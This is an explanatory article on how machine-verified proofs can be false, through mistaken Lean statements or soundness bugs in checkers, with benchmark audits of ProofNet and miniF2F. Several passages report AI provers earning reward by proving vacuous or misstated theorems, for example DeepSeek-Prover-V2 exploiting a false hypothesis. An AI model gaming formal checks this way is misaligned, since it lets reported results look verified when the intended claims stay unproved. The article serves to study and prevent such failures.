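# Wrong theorem statements and unsound proof checkers: two ways a machine-verified result can be false

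## What a verified result claims, and the two ways it can be wrong

A proof assistant is software that mechanically checks every step of a mathematical proof. Users write both the statement and its proof in a formal language. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check long arguments, and engineers use them to prove that programs do what they should. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are widely used examples.

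A result can pass the check and still mislead. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's checker and a second, independent checker both accepted it, but the proof was wrong. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains that it exploited a bug in Lean's checker. Eight months earlier Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, had proved problem 124 on the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was correct, but Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's observation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem followed from a known result.

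### From a typed statement to a checked proof

A formal proof includes every step, whereas a proof in a journal leaves most of them for the reader to supply. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check takes so many steps that in practice a computer does it. The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture have formal proofs.

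In Lean, a person or an AI model first writes a formal statement, which is the exact proposition to be proved, in Lean's own language. The proof comes next, usually as a script of short commands that each simplify what remains to be shown. Both texts leave out details. For example, `a - b` doesn't specify whether the subtraction is of natural numbers, integers or matrices. The elaborator, the larger part of the system, infers such details from context and translates the statement and proof into complete low-level terms.

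Those terms go to the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that checks a finished proof against the rules of the logic. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type, much as 7 is a term of the type of natural numbers. The kernel computes the term's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

Even if the elaborator, the proof commands and the AI model that wrote the script are full of bugs, the kernel should still reject any bad proof they produce. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion. According to *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of course notes, the kernel has a couple of thousand lines of code, compared with well over two million for Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics.

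The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must be correct for the verdict "verified" to be right. For a Lean theorem, this includes the kernel and the compiler and machine that run it. The elaborator is outside the TCB for proofs, since the kernel rechecks its output, but if it interprets a *statement* differently from a human reader, the kernel will check the wrong proposition. For software, the TCB can be different. Amazon uses SampCert, a library of random samplers with correctness proofs in Lean, in a privacy product. The code Amazon ships goes through a custom extractor instead of the Lean compiler, so its TCB includes the extractor and not the compiler, as slides from the Lean developers point out. The same slides describe Dafny, a program verifier that passes its proof obligations to an automatic solver, as having "a vast TCB".

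The TCB also has a part that is not software. An axiom is a proposition that the system accepts without proof, and Lean developments normally rest on three:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a construction merges related objects into one, the merged objects really are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: from the bare fact that a type has some element, one may pick an element.

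The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Any user can declare additional axioms, and a theorem that depends on one of these is no more trustworthy than that axiom.

### The chain behind the word "verified"

Let P be the claim that somebody intends and S the formal statement that stands in for it. A checker accepts a proof of S, and the reader concludes that P is true. The conclusion is safe only if all of the following hold:

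- S follows from the axioms.
- The S that the checker checked is the S that the reader is looking at.
- S means P.

A *misformalization*, or wrong statement, is an S that does not mean P. *Unsoundness* is the acceptance of an S that does not follow from the axioms, and the fault in the checker that allows it is a *soundness bug*. A file can also show the reader one statement when the checker has checked another, which is neither misformalization nor unsoundness. Any break in the chain can produce a *false verification*, which is a verdict of "verified" on a result whose intended claim is false or has no proof. The definition includes claims with no proof because a broken chain removes the reason for believing P without making P false.

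Programs can check whether S follows from the axioms and whether two formal statements are identical, because both questions concern formal objects. Whether S means P is a different kind of question, because P exists only in prose or in somebody's head. The lecture notes accordingly say that the kernel certifies a proof against a statement but never a statement against an intention. Even the prose can misstate the intended claim. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on Erdős 124, believed that the Lean statement faithfully rendered (a strengthening of) the conjecture on the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. The error was older than the website. According to the longer version of Tao's remark that a commenter posted on Hacker News, Erdős stated the problem in three papers and left out the hypothesis in two of them. So the Lean text could match the printed words and still miss the claim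 that Erdős meant.

The largest recent test of the whole chain came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* noted is too much for any human to digest. Six days later, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, there was still no conventional human-readable explanation.

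Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, went through it explicitly.

The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted its meaning. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on it sixteen months before the proof appeared, so it is unlikely that anyone changed the statement to suit the proof. To confirm that the library proved this statement, the community wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof that S follows from the axioms. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept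 a false proof.

The community also required that the library compile, and dozens of people reported that it did, each with the same exported proof. These criteria come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that appeared eight days before the proof and explains to mathematicians what such a claim is worth.

Alpöge conceded that "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Verification does not depend on tidy code. But verification also does not explain *why* the Riemann hypothesis is true, and for anyone who wants to know that, the messy code matters a good deal.

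Epoch AI, a research institute that tests models on 68 open conjectures, splits the work between humans and machines in the same way on a smaller scale. For 17 problems that had no formal statement, the institute generated one automatically, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom checked that it represented the original problem. A program called Comparator then checks whether a submission proves the trusted statement, but it cannot check whether that statement represents the original problem.

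### One claim, wrong in both ways

Natural numbers stop at zero, but a Lean function has to return something for every input. Subtraction of natural numbers therefore returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, and in Lean 2 - 3 is 0. (By a similar convention x/0 is 0.) Now suppose that a programmer at a bank wants to prove that no withdrawal takes an account below zero, and writes:

```
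theorem no_overdraft (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The first two lines are the statement that, for all natural numbers `balance` and `withdrawal`, the difference is at least zero. The last line is the proof, which cites the library fact that every natural number is at least zero. Lean correctly accepts the proof.

The intended claim is nevertheless false, because an account that holds 2 and pays out 3 is overdrawn by 1. With the same figures, the formal statement becomes 0 ≤ 0. The programmer declared both quantities as `Nat`, so the elaborator interpreted the minus sign as subtraction that returns 0 instead of a negative number, which makes the formal statement true for all values. This is a misformalization, and a better kernel would not catch it, because the proof is a valid proof of the formal statement.

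The repair is to declare the quantities as integers:

```
theorem no_overdraft (balance withdrawal : Int) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal :=
  ...
```

Now 2 - 3 is -1, and the statement means what the programmer intended. It is also false, so no proof can replace the dots as long as the axioms are consistent. A sound checker rejects every attempt, and the programmer learns that the claim needs the extra hypothesis `withdrawal ≤ balance`. Lean could accept this version only if its checker were faulty. If a soundness bug let someone build a term `bug` of type `False`, then `False.elim bug` would fill the gap and Lean would accept the theorem.

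In both cases the bank has a verified theorem and an overdrawn account, but the remedies are different. Running the proof through a second checker may well expose `bug`. It won't catch the error in the `Nat` version, because finding that error requires someone to read the statement and know how Lean subtracts natural numbers.

A wrong formal statement is not always easier to prove than the intended one. In July 2025 a repository claimed to contain a Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture predicts that if you start with any positive number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Aaron Liu noticed that the formal statement did not exclude zero (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Half of zero is zero, so the procedure never reaches 1 from there, which made the statement false. A sound checker rejects every proof of a false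 statement, so the dangerous misformalizations are the ones that leave the formal statement provable.

### Why a proof of False proves everything

`False` is the proposition that has no proof. If someone proves it anyway, every other proposition can be proved too. The traditional argument starts from some proposition A and its negation both holding. If A holds, then "A or B" holds for any proposition B. A's negation rules out A, so B must hold. Lean reaches the same result by case analysis. To draw a conclusion from a proof of some proposition, one handles each way that proof could have been constructed. There is no way to construct a proof of `False`, so there are no cases to handle and any conclusion follows.

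This explains why a soundness bug rarely stays confined to a single theorem. Suppose a bug let through only the integer version of `no_overdraft`. Applied to 2 and 3, the theorem yields 0 ≤ -1, which ordinary arithmetic refutes, and the contradiction is a proof of `False`. One accepted statement that Lean can also refute is therefore enough to prove every other statement. According to the release note for the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could make the kernel accept "a proof of False, or any other theorem". Kumar's route would have produced a proof of the Collatz conjecture as easily as a refutation.

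A misformalization does not spread like that. The `Nat` version of `no_overdraft` is a true theorem about truncated subtraction, so building on it in Lean will not produce a contradiction. Other proofs can safely use it, because the kernel uses it only for what it literally states. But it can mislead people who read it as a claim about bank accounts. A faulty definition also affects the theorems whose statements contain it. It can affect many of them, because a theorem's meaning depends on every definition its statement mentions and on the definitions beneath those, and Mathlib had 134,678 definitions in July 2026.

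A soundness bug could let a bad proof of any statement pass, while a wrong statement affects only the results that use it. The difference is smaller in practice, because a soundness bug does not invalidate the good proofs that people already have. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, wrote in a post-mortem excerpted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the Collatz bug was reachable only by sending a declaration straight to the kernel, past the front end that would have caught the error. He called it a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in the underlying theory. Once developers fix a bug of this kind, anyone can rerun old proofs through the new kernel, and the good ones will pass. A proof of `False` is also impossible to mistake for a legitimate result, but a wrong statement can look legitimate, so people must find and fix wrong statements one at a time.

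Which of the two failures turns up more often depends partly on who is looking for proofs. An *optimizer* here is any system that earns a reward when a checker accepts its proofs. The lecture notes list several AI provers whose training uses the compiler's verdict as the reward signal, including AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2. An optimizer need not intend to deceive. Its reward depends on the acceptance of S, not on P, so a proof of a misstated theorem earns the same reward as a proof of a faithful one, and so would an exploit of a kernel bug. Aristotle needed no trick to settle Erdős 124. The statement it received had an easy proof that nobody had noticed, and by Tao's account Aristotle found one within hours.

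## How a formal statement can differ from what was meant

The `Nat` version of `no_overdraft` was easy to prove, and the Collatz statement that admitted zero was impossible to prove. Both are misformalizations, but they differ in how the formal statement S relates logically to the intended claim P, which largely determines whether anyone notices the mistake.

### Five ways to get Goldbach's conjecture wrong

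Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, so a quick proof of anything that resembles it ought to arouse suspicion. In Lean it looks like this (the code stops where the proof would begin):

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even n) (h₂ : 2 < n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

The hypotheses come first. The conclusion, after the last colon, is that there are prime natural numbers p and q whose sum is n. Small mistakes change the statement in very different ways.

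| Slip | Relation of S to the conjecture | What a prover meets |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hypothesis `n.Prime` | Vacuous: no even prime exceeds 2, so no n meets all the hypotheses | A proof of a few lines |
| No `q.Prime` | Weaker: the conjecture implies S, but S does not give the conjecture | An easy proof, with p = 2 and q = n − 2 |
| Extra conclusion `p ≠ q`, for n above 6 | Stronger: S implies the conjecture, once someone checks 4 and 6 by hand | A task at least as hard as the conjecture |
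| No `2 < n` | False: n = 2 is a counterexample | No proof, but a quick disproof |
| `p - q` in place of `p + q` | Unrelated: a different unsolved problem | A success or failure that has no bearing on Goldbach |

A vacuous statement is as weak as possible because it follows from anything, and a false statement is as strong as possible because anything follows from it. A true statement stronger than P does the reader no harm, because its proof also establishes P.

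"Weaker" and "stronger" can't be defined by whether Lean can derive one statement from the other, because Lean can derive any theorem from any other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly. By that test, 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, which is whether one sentence of ordinary mathematics could faithfully describe both formal statements. A re-audit of an existing collection found 340 pairs labeled "equivalent" that failed this criterion because the two statements differed in their assumptions, quantifiers, domains or conclusions.

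### Silent errors and stuck proofs

When a formal statement is weak or vacuous, a prover succeeds and the checker correctly accepts the proof, so nothing prompts anyone to reread the statement. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) corrects a widely used set of competition problems. It singles out mistranslated problems that have been proved as the case evaluators most easily overlook and wrongly count as a success for the AI.

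A prover gets stuck on a false statement, but it can also get stuck on a true one that is too hard for it, so a failure alone doesn't show whether the prover is weak or somebody mistyped the problem. In the original miniF2F, Ospanov and colleagues found 16 statements that nobody could prove as written, because of slips such as missing brackets or the wrong library function. A disproof removes the ambiguity. In one case, a Lean user took a theorem about remainders modulo a prime p, set p to 2, and derived `False` in two lines.

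*Ground False* audited 367 textbook formalizations and found that 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful without being false.

Silent errors sometimes leave traces. One is a proof that comes too easily, like Aristotle's proof of Erdős 124. Another is a pair of accepted proofs whose results cannot both be right. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test in which provers receive the correct answer to a problem together with seven wrong ones. If a problem has a unique answer and Lean accepts proofs of two, the formal statement is unfaithful. Two judges agreed that 187 of the 225 statements flagged this way were unfaithful. Both had judged another 17 faithful, but changed their verdicts when they learned that Lean had accepted proofs of two answers. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that AI models proved both a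 conclusion and its negation in a few per cent of logic puzzles, usually because the formal premises contradicted each other.

A prover can also fail on a vacuous statement, because it has to find the contradiction. Some provers miss it, as the fourth root example below shows.

### Where a condition stands

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) distinguishes *specification errors*, which omit something, from *formalization errors*, which misrepresent something. According to the paper, an omission makes the statement weaker and easier to prove, while a misrepresentation can make it unprovable or turn it into a different claim. This distinction is a useful start, but the effect of an omission depends on which part of the statement the missing piece belonged to.

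Omitting part of the conclusion weakens the theorem. A 1983 Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases in which equality holds. Several Lean versions include only the inequality.

Omitting a hypothesis has the opposite effect, because the theorem then covers more cases. It may become false, as the Collatz statement did, or remain true. One example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues is a linear algebra exercise about a finite-dimensional space V, which the Lean version states for every vector space. The Lean statement is still true, although they call the missing hypothesis essential. The exercise needs a subspace that complements the null space of a linear map, and given the axiom of choice, which Lean has, every subspace of every vector space has a complement.

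The effect reverses again when the omission is *inside* a hypothesis. One problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms whose index divides n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides the nth term:

```
theorem divides_term (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

The formal statement omits the word "positive", so `ha` must also hold at n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum at n = 0 is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. No sequence satisfies `ha`, so the theorem is vacuously true.

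### How the mistakes arise

A single cause can lead to several of the outcomes in the table. Under one Lean setting, an undeclared name silently becomes a new variable. In *ProverBench*, a forum discussion that Rute (2025) opened about a problem set from the AI company DeepSeek, contributors found this mistake in several theorems. One was about the derivative of eˣ at the point e. The undeclared `e` became an arbitrary real number, but the theorem was still true because the formula holds everywhere. Another ended in "+ C", the constant of integration, and `C` also became arbitrary, which made the theorem false.

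**Conventions for undefined operations.** No real number has 0 as its reciprocal, yet Lean accepts this:

```
theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

The proof takes x = 0 and relies on the convention that x/0 is 0. Like truncated subtraction, this convention does not make the logic unsound, and a contributor to the Rocq forum thread *Division and Mod by 0* says the same about Rocq. But a reader may misunderstand the statement by assuming a nonzero divisor that it never mentions. In Rute's thread, Joseph Myers recommends adding a hypothesis that the arguments lie in the domain whenever a hypothesis involves a function with a restricted domain. If the conclusion involves such a function, he recommends adding that requirement to the conclusion, unless it is obvious. Here the corrected statement is `∃ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = 0`, which is false, as it should be.

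Truncated subtraction made the overdraft theorem true. It can as easily make a correct claim false:

```
theorem day_of_160 (t : ℕ) (ht : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) :
    t ^ 2 - 12 * t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2
```

On paper, t = 2 gives 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below 0, so 4 − 24 is 0 and the left side is 180.

**Numbers of the wrong type.** A miniF2F problem starts from a power of the fourth root of 11:

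```
theorem fourth_root (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25
```

The statement doesn't specify that the exponent `1 / 4` is a real number, so the elaborator uses natural numbers, where division rounds down and 1/4 is 0. The base is then 11⁰ = 1, every power of it is 1, and `h` becomes 1 = 1/5. Thomas Zhu reported in the same thread that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had exploited this false hypothesis, while another AI prover, Kimina-Prover, had not found it. The same rounding produces a false statement for the problem of finding the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9. The answer is 5, but in natural numbers 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 for every n below 9.

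**Contradictory hypotheses.** Besides `fourth_root`, a good example comes from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite periodic word W whose *smallest* period is N. In simplified form, the Lean version was:

```
theorem periodic_word (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (N : ℕ) (hN : 2 < N)
    (hW : Function.Periodic W N)
    (hmin : ∀ M < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W M) : ...
```

The last hypothesis, `hmin`, is meant to rule out smaller periods, but it also covers M = 0. Shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word, which contradicts `hmin`. A model derived `False` from this contradiction and so proved the Olympiad theorem without any combinatorics. Adding the condition 0 < M fixes the statement. A false axiom can cause the same problem in many theorems at once. One ProverBench file was meant to assume two properties of a particular linear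 function, but its axioms apply them to every linear function. The zero function violates them, so every theorem that can use those axioms is provable.

**Quantifiers in the wrong order.** These two lines contain the same symbols:

```
theorem no_largest : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ m : ℕ, n < m
theorem one_above_all : ∃ m : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n < m
```

The statement `∀ n, ∃ m, n < m` is true because every number has a larger one, and m may depend on n. Swapping the quantifiers gives `∃ m, ∀ n, n < m`, which is false because it requires a single m larger than every number, including itself. Writing `∀` before `∃` by mistake is more dangerous, because the result is weaker and may well be provable. For example, someone who wants one bound that works for all inputs gets a separate bound for each input. A ProverBench theorem has a related error. It should have stated that infinitely many fractions approximate a given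 number closely, but the Lean version requires a close fraction for every n without requiring that different n have different fractions, so a single fraction is enough.

**An extra or missing condition.** The triangle inequality is interesting only when x and y have opposite signs. With two helpful assumptions it loses its content, because both sides equal x + y:

```
theorem triangle (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
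    |x + y| ≤ |x| + |y|
```

Ospanov and colleagues list added assumptions and needlessly narrow types among the usual ways miniF2F statements became too simple. A type can narrow a claim without looking like a hypothesis. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) discusses a ProofNet exercise that covers both real and complex vector spaces, but whose Lean version covers only complex spaces.

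Conditions go missing from conclusions too. One exercise asks for a proof that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312:

```
theorem normal_sylow {G : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G]
    (hG : Fintype.card G = 312) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
```

The formal statement does not require p to be prime. For p = 1, the trivial subgroup, which contains only the identity element, qualifies, and it is normal in every group. Adding "p is prime" would not be enough, because the trivial subgroup also qualifies for p = 5, which does not divide 312.

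**An answer written into the statement.** A 2021 competition problem asks which x solves an equation:

```
theorem find_x (x : ℝ)
    (h : 2 + 1 / (1 + 1 / (2 + 2 / (3 + x))) = 144 / 53) :
    x = 3 / 4
```

The formal statement includes the answer, 3/4, so the prover only has to confirm what a contestant would have to find. One of the corrected versions by Ospanov and colleagues includes the multiple-choice options in the formal statement and makes the model choose. Another error makes the formal statement harder than the original problem. Lean gives the fractions a value even where a denominator is zero, so the prover must rule out cases that a contestant never considers. A user in Rute's thread could not get DeepSeek's model to finish the proof.

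**A wrong auxiliary definition.** Given 997 points in the plane, an Asian Pacific Olympiad problem asks for a proof that the midpoints of all pairs form at least 1991 different points, which the problem colours red. An early CombiBench version defined the red points roughly like this:

```
noncomputable def redPoints {k : ℕ} (pt : Fin k → ℝ × ℝ) :
    Finset (ℝ × ℝ) :=
  Finset.univ.image fun ij : Fin k × Fin k =>
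    midpoint ℝ (pt ij.1) (pt ij.2)
```

The formal definition colors the midpoint of every pair of points red, and its pairs include each point paired with itself, so all 997 original points count as red. The theorem also failed to require that the points be distinct, which made it false, because if all 997 are in the same place there is only one red point. This second mistake hid the first, which would have left the theorem true but weaker than the Olympiad problem if the maintainers had added only distinctness. They fixed both mistakes.

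A formal statement can also use the wrong library definition. *Documenting lean pitfalls* (Voss, 2025) gives distance in `Fin n → ℝ` as an example. A newcomer might choose this type for points in n-dimensional space, but Mathlib measures distance there by the largest difference between coordinates, so (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 4 apart instead of 5.

Sometimes the formalization is accurate and the original statement is wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) lists textbook-style claims, such as ones about "any proper normal subgroup", that fail for the trivial subgroup. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) found that the printed theorem was false in 7 of 50 papers from the journal because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. A literal formalization of such a theorem is also false, and getting stuck on its proof exposes an error that human readers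 had been mentally correcting.

### Specifications of programs

A specification is a formal statement about a program, so the same classification applies, with one addition: whoever searches for the proof may also be free to choose the program. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies that the output must be in ascending order:

```
def Sorts (f : List ℕ → List ℕ) : Prop :=
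  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that each element is at most as large as every later one. A function that discards its input meets the specification:

```
def cheat (_ : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem cheat_sorts : Sorts cheat :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The empty list has no elements out of order, so the proof needs only one library fact. The specification is weaker than intended because it doesn't relate the output to the input.

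The obvious repairs don't all work. If the programmer adds that output and input have the same length, a function can turn [3, 1, 3] into [0, 0, 0]. If the requirement is instead that the same numbers occur in both lists, the function may return [1, 3] and drop the duplicate. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, with each number occurring equally often:

```
def Sorts (f : List ℕ → List ℕ) : Prop :=
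  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f l).Perm l
```

With both conditions, the specification allows exactly one output for each list of natural numbers. It doesn't restrict running time, so a function that tries every rearrangement would pass.

A mistake can also make the specification too strong for any program to meet. If it uses `<` instead of `≤`, the output for [3, 3] must be strictly ascending and still contain 3 twice. A programmer who keeps failing to verify a correct sorting routine will eventually check the specification.

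Preconditions, which are hypotheses about the input, bring vacuity back. Let the function handle lists of 1 to 64 elements, and let the programmer swap the two bounds:

```
theorem anything_sorts (f : List ℕ → List ℕ) (l : List ℕ)
    (h : l.length ≤ 1 ∧ 64 ≤ l.length) :
    (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f l).Perm l := by
  exfalso; omega
```

No list has both at most 1 element and at least 64, so no call to the program satisfies the precondition. The first command in the proof replaces the goal with `False`, and the second derives the contradiction from the arithmetic. The theorem is therefore true of every function f, including `cheat`, even with its repaired conclusion.

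Outside textbook examples, people usually reach the right specification gradually. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, whose developers had to revise its formal specification many times to match the behaviour they intended.

### When the official wording is not the question people care about

In every example so far it was fairly clear what P was. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, with a written proof and a Lean formalization. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some point.

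The official problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows several kinds of solution. Option C permits an external force that acts on the fluid, and as Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports, OpenAI's proof relies on a carefully constructed one. Most experts have in mind the equations without any force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but "the most important problem is unsolved". Three other mathematicians then proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. (In November Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted a separate, AI-assisted claim of an unforced blow-up, which according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* nobody outside the team had yet checked.)

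Option C requires an initial flow and some permitted force that together lead to a breakdown. The experts' version requires a breakdown when the force is zero. Zero is a permitted force, so an unforced blow-up would prove option C, but a forced one would not prove the experts' version. Option C is therefore weaker than the version most experts care about, much as Goldbach's conjecture is weaker without `q.Prime`.

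Whether the Lean theorem is a misformalization depends on which claim it is meant to express. If that claim is option C, and the Lean text states option C correctly, the formalization is faithful. For the prize, the published rules determine which claim is meant. With Erdős 124, there was evidence that the printed wording differed from what the author intended. In the Clay problem, the force is part of the official text, so critics are objecting to the wording of the problem, not its translation into Lean. Not everyone agrees with them. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach with a force, points out that all known fluids are subject to some external force.

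A summary of a theorem can mislead even when the formal statement is faithful. OpenAI's announcement summarizes the result by stating that "the dynamics of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity", but that sentence does not mention the external force in option C, the version that was formalized. Readers may think the result covers fluids with no external force, but the Lean theorem does not show that.

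## How many benchmark statements are wrong, and what that does to scores

Most of the evidence on how often formal statements are wrong comes from benchmarks, which are collections of problems for testing AI systems. A typical item pairs a problem in ordinary language with a Lean statement of it, so an auditor can compare the two. An AI prover scores a point when Lean accepts its proof of the Lean statement.

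### ProofNet

ProofNet is a set of exercises from undergraduate textbooks. *Ground False*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examined 367 of its statements and found 104 that were false and another 100 that were unfaithful in other ways, or 56% in total.

The audit combined Lean checks of whether a statement is provable, a language model that judged faithfulness, and human review. The evidence is stronger for the statements disproved in Lean, because a proof of the negation settles that a statement is false and anyone can rerun it. Classifying the other 100 required someone to judge what the textbook meant.

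False statements limit the score a prover can reach. If 104 of 367 statements are false, even a perfect prover can't score above 72%. False statements also shrink the differences between provers. If one prover can prove 80% of the true statements and another 60%, they would score about 57% and 43% on the whole set, so a gap of 20 points becomes a gap of 14.

The effect is worse for autoformalization, where the AI system writes the formal statement itself. Graders commonly test whether that statement is equivalent to the benchmark's own Lean statement, the reference. If the reference is wrong, a correct translation loses the point. A wrong translation can also pass because it makes the same mistake as the reference or because both are false (any two false statements imply each other). *Ground False* calls this "coincidental agreement" and reports that it narrows the gaps between models, as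 the ceiling does.

In a made-up example, model A translates 80% of problems correctly, model B translates 60% correctly, and 56% of the references are wrong. If the wrong references are spread evenly over easy and hard problems, A gets credit for about 35% and B for about 26%. If a fifth of the wrong translations on problems with wrong references also match the reference by accident, B gains more because it makes more mistakes, and the scores become roughly 37% and 31%. The original 20-point gap shrinks to less than 7 points.

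In a November 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute suggested that ProofNet should probably have asked provers to prove *or disprove* each theorem. That would remove the ceiling that false statements put on scores, since a disproof would earn the point, but it would not help with statements that are too weak.

*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), an earlier audit, found a much lower error rate. It reported errors in 31.8% of the entries in Lean 4 versions of ProofNet and led to a corrected set called ProofNet#. ProofNet was written for Lean 3 and other people converted it to Lean 4, so the two audits may have started from different versions. The later audit may also have been stricter. For example, it rejected the exercise about real and complex vector spaces because the Lean version covers only the complex ones.

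The 56% doesn't carry over to other benchmarks. Using the same procedure on six others, *Ground False* found that 4.8% to 60.0% of statements were unfaithful, and it attributes the spread to how carefully people assembled each benchmark. A corrected version of ProofNet, ProofNet-Verified, is public.

### miniF2F

miniF2F contains 488 competition problems, half of them for testing and half for validation. Ospanov and colleagues found a mismatch between the English and the Lean version in more than half of them, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. They then measured how provers did on three groups of repaired problems: 16 that had been unprovable, 88 that had been simplified and 81 that had been "excessively simplified". If no problem is in two groups, that makes 185, or 38% of the benchmark. Other mismatches were faults in the English text, which might omit a condition or leave out the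 answer that the Lean statement gave away.

The repairs moved scores in both directions. The best prover in the study, Goedel-Prover-V2, could now solve 8 of the 13 test problems that had been unprovable. On the excessively simplified test problems it went from 42 out of 45 to 36, and on the corresponding validation problems from 31 out of 36 to 19. The simplified problems outnumbered the unprovable ones by far, so the net effect was a drop. Goedel-Prover-V2's test score fell from 82.0% to 74.2%, and the other four provers also lost ground. (Some of that may be memory. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that autoformalizers had seen the original miniF2F in training, and the same could be true of provers.)

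The paper's headline result is about a full pipeline, which starts from the English problem as a contestant would:

1. An autoformalizer translates the problem into Lean. The researchers kept the first translation that compiled and that human experts judged faithful to the text.
2. A prover tries to prove the translated statement.
3. The researchers compare the proved theorem with the original problem.

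They scored the pipeline under two rules. One gives credit for any proof that Lean accepts. The other, which they call the Olympiad setting, gives nothing for a proof of an excessively simplified problem. These are the test scores of the strongest combination, the Kimina autoformalizer with Goedel-Prover-V2:

| Version of miniF2F | Any accepted proof | Olympiad setting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
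| Corrected, answers given | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, competition wording | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original set, scores under the two rules differ by 28 percentage points. The difference is about 69 of 244 problems for which Lean correctly accepted a proof but the researchers gave no credit.

The abstract describes an improvement from 40% to 70%, but those figures belong to different provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 rose from 40% to 60%, and Goedel-Prover-V2 rose from 49% to 70%. Both gained about 20 points, so the comparison still holds.

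The score rose because the problem text had been changed to agree with the Lean statements, so more of the pipeline's accepted proofs counted, even though the share of accepted proofs fell slightly, from 77.5% to 74.2%. In this version, the text gives the answer wherever the Lean statement does. The last row, where the best score is 61.5%, reflects the situation of a contestant who has to find the answer. The 70% mainly shows that a benchmark's score can be interpreted when its problem text and Lean statements match.

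### Ten thousand statements, scanned by machine

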